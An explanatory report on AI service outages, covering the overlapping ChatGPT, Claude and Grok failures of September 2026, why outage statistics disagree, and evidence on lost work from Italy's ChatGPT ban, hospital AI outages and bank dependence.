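In their accounts of the outages, OpenAI, DeepSeek, the prosecutors and the security companies all described hostile traffic. None of them reported signs of the latency attacks that researchers have built in laboratories, which make models write or reason for longer than usual.

These attacks might have included prompts that take a lot of computation to answer, even though the public accounts do not mention them. XLab said the proxied requests to DeepSeek imitated normal users, but it did not say what the requests asked the model to do. If some asked for very long answers, an outsider watching the network would have had trouble noticing.

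A flood requires no knowledge of the model or its server, and the same tool works on many kinds of target. Anonymous Sudan's alleged victims also included a Los Angeles hospital and a fan-fiction archive. A latency attack may require days of testing against one service, and it can stop working when the provider changes its model or adds GPUs. These differences may help explain why attackers chose floods, since cost alone doesn't. Anonymous Sudan charged $150 a day for up to 100 attacks, or $1.50 each for a customer who used them all, while each laboratory run of Fill and Squeeze, the attack on shared cache memory described earlier, cost less than a dollar.

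## The outage of three AI providers on 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Companies that had planned to use one as a backup for another may have found both down. None of the providers' public statements mentions an attack, unlike those made when attackers flooded ChatGPT and DeepSeek with traffic.

### The morning in Pacific time

The table combines the times WIRED reported with copies of the companies' notices in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) and *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026). xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI.

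| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Anthropic begins reporting errors in its Claude models |
| 6:30 | xAI begins investigating an outage of Grok |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI, according to its later statement |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opens an incident for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place, according to the same statement |
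| 8:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have errors |
| 8:50 | OpenAI's status page says the company is monitoring the recovery |
| 9:16 | Anthropic's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 10:05 | xAI closes its incident |

Sources differ on when OpenAI recovered. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15, forty minutes before the end time listed on the copied status page. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a second period of errors at OpenAI after the first fix, which may explain the difference.

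The length of the overlap depends on when OpenAI's service is counted as restored. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, which is the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Anthropic's errors. If OpenAI's first fix had fully restored its service at 8:17, the overlap would have been 34 minutes. Many requests may have succeeded during the overlap, because Anthropic reported "elevated errors" and OpenAI said its fault affected "some users".

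Each company has confirmed a cause only for its own service. xAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue. None of them had published a detailed explanation by the following day, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. OpenAI has since marked its incident page "Write-up published".

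Google's Gemini may also have had problems. Some users reported timeouts and server errors, but Google confirmed only a partial problem with newly created access keys for developers. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) nevertheless lists a Gemini outage among those "confirmed by the companies". The entry is labelled "AI generated", and WIRED found no incident on Google's status dashboard.

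### Two rivals with one data centre

Claude and Grok probably failed for related reasons. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. After the September outage, xAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company named neither the partners nor the cause of the fault. Musk promised "corrective action". Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and has not said whether the Memphis data centre was involved.

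The errors that Claude's users saw also fit a loss of machines. A machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records "529 Overloaded" messages, which a service sends when it has too little capacity for the requests it receives. A rush of users would produce the same message. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers, which include Amazon and Google, but separate faults could equally have ended at different times.

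The two failures started within seven minutes of each other, which would be unusual if they were unrelated. Claude had 39 days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2026, by Ookla's count. At that rate, assuming one outage per disrupted day and random start times, the chance of a Claude outage starting within seven minutes of Grok's would be about 0.4%. The true chance of a coincidence is probably higher, because outages don't start at random times. This one began shortly before 9:30 a.m. on the American east coast, when people start work and demand rises.

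If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, and the fault must have affected those too. A failure in a shared power supply or network could have done that, but xAI didn't say in its statement which equipment failed.

### How a shared cause weakens a backup

A customer who pays for two providers expects them to fail at different times. Suppose each is down for a share p of the year and a share c of that downtime comes from a cause they have in common. If the rest of their downtime is independent, the share of the year when both are down is approximately:

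both down = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. For two providers that are each down 1% of the time, the formula gives:

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time both are down in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |
| 100% | 88 hours |

If half of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, the customer has neither service for about 44 hours a year, 50 times as long as if the outages were independent. Even if only 1% of the downtime has a shared cause, the customer is without both services for nearly twice as long as with independent outages.

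Each provider in this example is still down 1% of the time, so the customer can't find the danger by comparing uptime figures and has to know which suppliers the two companies share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't assess this risk when several providers fail together without a clear explanation.

Two services from the same provider can also fail together. xAI's status page listed separate programming interfaces for the eastern and western United States, and Xinhua reports that both had disruptions. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained little. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times.

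If a third provider fails independently of the first two and is also down 1% of the time, all three would be down together for only about 26 minutes a year, even if the first two share half their downtime. This estimate assumes that the third provider can handle the customers who arrive when the others fail.

### Whether users leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT

Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and brought it down. A provider's load after such a move is:

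load = u × (1 + s × R)

Here u is the share of the provider's capacity that is normally in use, R is the number of users its failed rivals have for each of its own, and s is the share of the rivals' users who switch to it. The formula assumes every user needs the same amount of computing. The table sets u at 60%, the target of the production system described at the start.

| Share of users who switch | Rivals have a fifth as many users | Rivals have twice as many users | Rivals have ten times as many users |
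|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 72% | 120% |
| 25% | 63% | 90% | 210% |
| 50% | 66% | 120% | 360% |
| 100% | 72% | 180% | 660% |

The middle column describes three providers of equal size, two of which have failed. The remaining provider runs out of capacity once more than a third of the others' users arrive, and long queues form before that because waiting times rise steeply near the limit. A small provider can fail when only a few percent of a very large provider's users switch to it, while a very large provider could absorb all the users of two small ones.

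This makes an overload of ChatGPT less likely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), OpenAI's platform has 900 million weekly users, so it probably had many more users than Claude and Grok combined. The formula could still understate the extra load, because a programmer running coding agents uses far more computing than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question.

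The symptoms also fit OpenAI's explanation of a routing error better than a shortage of computing capacity. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a summary that is machine-written too, describes failed logins and "404" errors, which mean that a server can't find the requested page. ChatGPT also kept working for more than an hour after the other two had failed. No source reports that a surge led engineers to change the routing and make a mistake, though this is possible.

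An outage in June 2024 is a better precedent for users overwhelming another provider. One morning that month, while ChatGPT was down, the AI search service Perplexity told users it was over capacity because of a surge in requests. Claude failed at about the same time, but its website showed a technical error that didn't mention demand. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Claude and Perplexity recovered at around the same time, though Perplexity continued to have intermittent outages. Perplexity was much smaller than ChatGPT, so a small share of ChatGPT's users would have been enough to overload it.

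Gemini's slow responses in September 2026 could have had the same cause. But without traffic figures from Google, it is impossible to tell whether new users slowed the service, an ordinary fault did, or people noticed small problems because they had read about the other outages.

### How likely a coincidence was

OpenAI's failure may have coincided with the other two by chance, since outages are common. The Next Web counted four incidents at OpenAI in four days in late July, and Rigsby reports in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* that ChatGPT also had an outage on the Monday before the three-provider failure. But Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once.

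A rough estimate is possible from the number of incidents. If they start at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that at least one starts during a period of w hours is:

chance = 1 − e^(−r × w)

Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) counts 10 incidents on OpenAI's programming interface in September, or one every 72 hours. At least one of Claude and Grok had problems for 3.7 hours on the morning of 3 September, so the chance that an OpenAI incident would start during that time was about 5%. At August's rate of three incidents a month, it would have been 1.5%. A coincidence on that particular morning was therefore unlikely, but over twenty Claude or Grok outages of that length, the chance that an OpenAI incident would start during at least one would be 64% at September's rate.

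Most of the incidents in Pingoru's count were probably smaller than this one. Users worldwide filed more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, the chatbot's highest total in over a year. If an outage that big happens once a year, the chance of it starting in a given 3.7-hour period is about 1 in 2,400. But OpenAI listed the incident as minor on its status page, and the failure of two other chatbots may have increased the number of complaints. By these estimates, a coincidence is plausible if the fault was routine but hard to believe if it was exceptional.

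OpenAI has described a similar fault on another occasion. A configuration update introduced routing changes that an internal service couldn't handle. The service could no longer retrieve user data, so logins and other requests failed. Errors returned after engineers first restored service. A routing error can therefore occur without a surge of customers from other providers. A fault at a shared cloud provider is also an unlikely explanation, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services on 3 September. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

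OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the day of the outage. During the outage, when the launch was still only a rumour, Miller (2026) called the timing notable in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, but she claimed no connection. Releasing a model can require changes to how a service directs its traffic, so a link is conceivable, but no source reports one.

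The evidence is therefore strongest for a connection between Claude and Grok, and weak for one between either of them and ChatGPT.

### Why outage counts disagree

The failures in September followed a sharp rise in complaints about AI services. Ookla counted six days with major disruptions in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Its count is based on 3.72 million reports about four AI services and two cloud providers, which American users made to Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla: AI Outages Are Becoming a Business Reliability Problem* (2026), Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

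These figures depend on how many people use a service as well as how often it fails. Suppose a service normally gets 100 reports a day and an outage produces 400. That is below Ookla's threshold of ten times the normal number, so the day doesn't count. If the number of users then triples, an identical outage produces 1,200 reports, and the day counts unless Ookla has also raised its estimate of what is normal. Claude was growing quickly, so some of its 39 days may reflect its having more users. But growth is unlikely to account for all of the increase, because the outages also appear in Anthropic's own notices.

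Downdetector's figures for 3 September show how much the number of outage reports depends on a service's audience. At around 8:00 Pacific time it had more than 35,000 American reports about ChatGPT, about 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026). Claude had by then been failing for more than an hour and a half, and ChatGPT for less than twenty minutes. Pulsetic, which collects reports from its own visitors, received more about Claude, with a peak of 185 an hour compared with 11 for OpenAI. Neither count measures the share of requests that failed. Both can also miss a program that stops working overnight, when nobody is there to report it.

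Providers' own records avoid some of these problems, but the results depend on how an outage is defined. Pingoru counted at least one open incident on OpenAI's programming interface for 879 of the 4,392 hours from April to September 2026, or 20%. The share was 54% in June and 1% in August. Another version of Pingoru's page lists only 39 hours and 21 minutes of downtime between 27 January and 7 October, or about 0.65%. Both figures are based on OpenAI's status page, but the 20% includes incidents of any severity, and a minor incident can stay open for days while almost everything works.

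The length of a single outage can be uncertain. Anthropic's incident of 24 August stayed open for 3 hours and 24 minutes, but Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) shows that users had elevated errors for only 2 hours and 46 minutes. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6384* (2026) lists another major incident that month, which lasted 1 hour and 34 minutes, bringing the total for the two to about five hours. This total and the 11 hours that Pingoru gives for OpenAI's interface in August can't be used to compare the providers' reliability, because the OpenAI figure includes incidents of every severity and the Claude total covers only two major ones.

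An average availability figure can also hide a complete outage for some customers. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) warns that the company's availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. If a model that receives 5% of a provider's requests fails for a whole day and everything else works, the provider can report 95% availability for that day, even though customers whose software uses only that model had no service.

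## What bans and outages show about the cost of losing a model

Outage counts record incidents and complaints, but they don't measure how much work people lost. To estimate that, economists look for interruptions that affect some people and miss others, then compare how the two groups' work changed. They call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before)

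If Italian programmers' output falls by 5% in a week when French programmers' output falls by 3%, the method attributes the 2-percentage-point difference to whatever happened only in Italy. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

### Programmers during Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ruled on 31 March 2023 that ChatGPT violated European privacy law. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the same day and restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The decision was largely unexpected, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), so Italian companies had little chance to prepare.

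GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records the time of every change. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used these records to compare more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the country's ChatGPT ban.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On an average day 2.4% of users published one, and the ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation in their profile, and it was no longer detectable from the third working day. Three broader measures of the same users' activity showed no clear change.

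Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. They measured whether a user produced any output on a given day and whether the user closed an issue, GitHub's term for a listed bug or task. They counted users who opened their accounts before 2017 as experienced.

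| Users | Days with any output | Change under the ban (points) | Days with an issue closed | Change under the ban (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 | 1.4% | −0.45 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.2 |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 2.0% | −0.8 |

The clearest of these changes is that users as a whole closed about a third fewer issues than normal. The rise in output among less experienced users and the fall in issues closed by experienced ones are statistically weaker. The 95% confidence interval for all users' output runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

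These averages include Italians who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the users in the study relied on it, a 4% fall overall could mean a 16% fall among them. The results suggest a collapse in Italian programming was very unlikely, but they don't rule out substantial losses for heavy users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners produced more without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty code that they couldn't easily correct. They cite an evaluation in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The tool may also have distracted beginners. Coding models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what beginners would lose today.

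Many Italians could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's Italian address by sending their traffic through another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. They thought the time people spent looking for a way around the ban explained the brief drop in releases.

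GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working throughout. The later paper also lists Google's Bard as an available alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard didn't reach Europe until July 2023. Even without Bard, the programmers who obeyed the block lost only one of their tools.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues looked for the ban's effect in the stock market. They paired 228 listed Italian companies with companies elsewhere in the European Union or in Britain that were in the same industry and similar in size and profitability. They classed information companies and professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because language models can do or assist with many of their tasks.

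During the ban, the returns of exposed companies were about 4% lower than those of other companies in Italy, but 4.7% higher among the matched companies abroad. More than half of the 8.7 percentage point difference therefore came from gains abroad. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

Even a 4% fall is too large to reflect only four weeks of lost work. A company that earns 5% of its market value in a year earns about 0.4% of it in four weeks, so losing all of that profit would explain only a tenth of the fall. Investors may have worried about how Europe would regulate AI in the long run. The exposed companies' shares did not rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues also link to doubts about regulation. Some exposed companies sold AI themselves. Shares in Expert.ai, which had built OpenAI's technology into its product,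 fell about 8% on the day of the announcement.

The team's results for financial analysts are closer to a measure of lost work. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts in other countries who followed the same Italian companies, so news about a company should have affected both groups. Relative to the foreign group, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue at least one forecast in a month. The sample was small, with 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy. But *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the published version of the study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, supports the explanation that losing access to AI caused the drop. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban.

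Access to workarounds may explain why analysts were affected for longer than programmers. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, while a programmer working independently can install one in minutes. The same block can therefore disrupt a large employer more than a freelancer, even if both use the model equally.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

A VPN can't restore access during an outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when traders had something new to read and a reason to hurry. Fewer people used these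 models in 2023 than now, so a similar outage today might affect trading differently.

Lower trading volume during an outage isn't necessarily an economic loss. A trader who waits for ChatGPT to come back may make the same trade an hour later, and one who skips a bad trade is better off. The harm to the market is that prices reflect news more slowly, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds signs of this during outages. Its theoretical model also predicts that the benefit of language models to the market rises with adoption only up to a point. Beyond that, too many traders make the same mistakes at once, so losing the models would do less harm to the accuracy of prices.

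Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market are "unwarranted", because large institutions also use competing tools. This is reasonable as long as the competitors are working, but when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together one morning in September 2026, an institution would have needed a fourth provider or a way to work without any.

### Four days of office work without a model

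More recent evidence about office work comes from a much smaller study. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, including students, a software developer and a private English teacher, to avoid them for four working days. The participants wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

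Most of their responses fell between carrying on as usual and stopping work. One graduate student put tasks off until the study ended and sent her professor emails in English that she would normally have asked ChatGPT to correct. The teacher took longer to find materials, so she changed her schedule or worked overtime. Others went back to search engines, which now seemed laborious, or asked colleagues. Participants were reluctant to bother other people, but two found human help more useful than a model's.

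Some participants also said that they understood their work better or felt more responsible for it. A count of completed tasks would include neither this benefit nor the poorer English in the emails.

The study has no comparison group and didn't measure output, so it can't show how much work the participants lost. They also knew when the four days would end and could choose whether to take part. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a programming assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A real outage can happen when an assignment is due, and it would probably have disrupted her work more than the experiment did.

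### Models withdrawn by decision

A provider can also withdraw a model while its servers are working normally. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

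The Department of Commerce cited national security as the reason for the order, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government had not disclosed the order's full technical basis, according to the software company Appwrite in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026).

Unlike Italy's ban, this one could not be avoided by connecting through another country. But Anthropic's other models, which customers had been using until a few days earlier, remained available. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in those few days. A suspension of the same length, 19 days, would probably have cost customers much more if they had been using the model for a year.

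After a suspension ends, the service may not be the same as before. McCann warned businesses to expect new safeguards and changes to access. When Anthropic reopened its own platforms, customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were still waiting for access.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX had just bought. It proposed 12 November as the final day, giving 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company can't be confident that SpaceX will respect OpenAI's terms of use, because Elon Musk's companies have violated contracts before.

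Shah and Kalia (2026), reporting for Reuters, add that OpenAI accuses the social network X of breaching an earlier agreement, and that the Cursor contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also sells a competing product, Codex, and the research firm IDC argues that the withdrawal strengthens it.

Cursor's users won't necessarily lose OpenAI's models. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers can still connect supported models with their own access keys, so they would deal with OpenAI directly. Cursor also offers models from other companies. Users will mainly have to spend time changing their setup and do without future OpenAI models in Cursor's own menu. Advance notice makes both easier to manage, since a team can test another model before November instead of looking for one after its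 tool stops working.

### Why the loss need not grow with adoption

Companies depend on AI much more than they did during the Italian ban. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% the year before. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May.

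None of these figures estimates what an outage would cost. The Census figure counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has built its whole product on a model. Anthropic's figure is the share of code that Claude writes, but engineers could still write some of that code themselves, and they also do work other than writing code.

If a tool multiplies a worker's output by m, and the worker returns to the old speed without it, the share of output lost is:

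share lost = 1 − 1 ÷ m

*Beyond Code* (2025) cites a field experiment in which programmers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. If losing Copilot only reversed that gain, their output would fall by about 21%. An outage would cut output by 90% only if the tool made people ten times as productive, or if they could not do most of the work without it. Public alarm during the Italian ban was also greater than the measured effects on programmers. Some developers described ChatGPT as essential to their daily routine, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

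The final loss also depends on what people do during the outage and after it. A simple way to write this is:

loss = v × t × d × (1 − s) × (1 − c)

Here v is the value of the work normally done in an hour, t is the length of the outage in hours, and d is the share of output that would stop without a substitute. A substitute keeps a share s of that output going, and people later catch up on a share c of the rest.

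Suppose a company produces $10,000 of work an hour, a fifth of which depends on a model that fails for three hours. With no alternative, $6,000 of work stops. If another model or older methods cover half of it, only $3,000 of work stops, and if staff later make up two-thirds of that, the company loses $1,000. If its dependence doubles to 40% but a substitute covers three-quarters of the affected work, it still loses $1,000, assuming staff again make up two-thirds of the work that stops. If the substitute fails in the same outage, the loss is $4,000.

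The length of the outage changes the other terms too. For people who need time to find a substitute, s starts low and rises later, as it did for the Italians once they had set up their VPNs. Catching up also gets harder as an outage goes on. An employee whose output falls by a fifth for three hours has 36 minutes of work to make up, which may fit into the same day. After four 40-hour weeks the backlog is 32 hours, and some of that work will have missed its deadline.

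Some work can't wait even an hour. A customer who gets no reply from a support chatbot may go elsewhere, and a trader has to respond to the morning's news the same day. An unsupervised agent can't improvise as the people in the diary study did, so if its software calls only one model, s is zero until someone changes the program.

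## Hospitals and banks that rely on AI, and the rules they face

When a hospital loses an AI tool, its doctors usually go back to relying on their own skill, which may have declined as they got used to the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Examinations by doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

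### Doctors' unaided skill after AI arrives

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used the software on only some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

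The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This 6-point fall (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex. It means that doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. But they found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the study doesn't show that they missed more of the growths most likely to become cancer.

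The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier schedule could have lowered the detection rate. Total workload may have grown less than this, because the figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

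One of the study's results supports the critics. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the examinations that used AI, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If AI helped doctors when it was on and harmed them only when it was off, the rate with AI should have been higher than the original rate. The drop could be due to chance, or the patients or working conditions could have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues see the low unaided rate as a reason to doubt earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy, which may have compared AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already been weakened by using it.

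A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

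| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. An average of 17 months passed between the first period and the last, so the less experienced doctors could have improved through ordinary practice, which would have hidden a loss.

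Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone for good. An outage is more like the Polish case, since the tool disappears while doctors are still used to it. But the evidence that they would then perform worse is thin. A review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

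If the loss of skill is real, a hospital could badly underestimate the effect of an outage. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that started at 28.4% would then reach 36.5%. If its doctors kept their old skill, losing the AI would lower detection by 8.1 points, or 81 patients in every 1,000. If their unaided rate had fallen to 22.4%, the same outage would lower detection by 14.1 points, or 141 patients in every 1,000. The difference between the two cases is probably smaller than this, because some of the 8.1 points may come from weakened skills among doctors in the trials' comparison groups.

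Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that the danger is AI support becoming "suddenly unavailable", for instance after a cyberattack. In the previous section's loss formula, lost skill reduces s, the share of the work that a substitute can keep going.

### Outages in hospitals

No published case appears to show that the failure of an AI model harmed patients. Hospitals have recorded such failures, but in conditions that limited the damage or made it hard to measure.

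In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for broken bones in X-rays at a children's emergency department in Leipzig. It was supposed to run every second day for six months, during evenings and nights when junior doctors read the images. Disk failures, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems made it unavailable on about 16 days of the study. The software ran on the hospital's own server, so hospitals can lose access to AI even if they don't use the cloud.

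The hospital corrected 8.6% of the junior doctors' diagnoses the next day when they worked without AI, compared with 5.7% when they had it. Eight corrections changed the child's treatment when the doctors had no AI, compared with one when they did. Both differences could be due to chance, and the figures without AI combine the outages with the days when the researchers had switched the software off. At least two specialists reviewed every case the next day, which limited how long a mistake could go unnoticed.

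*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer outage in Taipei, where an AI system ran in an emergency department for three months. A hardware fault stopped it for 14 days, or 15% of the study. The outage had no effect on patients because the researchers hid the system's results from the doctors. It might have affected them if the hospital had used the AI to decide which X-rays to read first. The system took a median of 10.6 seconds per image, while a radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. Only about a quarter of the system's alarms were correct, though, so the outage would also have spared doctors many false alarms.

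Hospitals have more experience with losing other software than with losing AI models. In June 2017, malware disabled several services of Nuance, whose software turned doctors' dictation into medical notes. Health Data Management's *Nuance struggling to recover after Petya cyber attack* reports that hospitals lost doctors' instructions to patients and some doctors went back to pen and paper. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, with 25 hospitals and 3,600 doctors, had no estimate of when the service would return.

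Michigan Medicine got around the problem by giving every provider another dictation program, Dragon, along with microphones and training, according to the University of Michigan's *Teams respond swiftly to malware attack on vendor* (2017). Dragon was also a Nuance product, but Imaging Technology News (2017) reported that the attack had not affected Nuance's Dragon Medical One service and that more customers were turning to it. A second product from the same supplier can be a useful fallback if it runs on separate systems, though a hospital may only find out during an attack whether it does.

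Problems with paperwork alone can delay care. In 2026, a network outage took down computers at more than 12 hospitals of Boston's Mass General Brigham. According to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026), staff used paper forms and most care continued, but the outage affected some elective procedures. One patient had to stay in hospital because staff couldn't complete the electronic documents for his transfer. If an AI system that writes discharge papers failed, it could cause the same kind of delay.

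An outage is riskier where AI replaces a doctor than where it assists one. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* examined plans to let AI read breast-screening images on its own and listed a system shutdown among the events that could delay diagnoses. A hospital that had reduced its staff because of the AI might not have enough radiologists to catch up.

Few people track harm from AI outages, so the lack of known harm is weak evidence that outages are harmless. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that American healthcare has no central system for tracking AI errors. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, began collecting reports of AI malfunctions in August 2026.

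### Bank work that can and cannot wait

More than 75% of British financial firms use AI, and insurers and international banks use it most, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026). Firms use it for administration and for core services such as insurance processing, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Government failure to manage AI risks exposes UK to ‘serious harm’* (2026).

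Much of this work can wait if a model fails. An employee can summarise a report in the afternoon instead of the morning, and an insurer can usually process a claim a day late. But banks need to check a payment for fraud immediately, because the customer is standing at the till or expects the money to arrive at once. EU law gives banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros.

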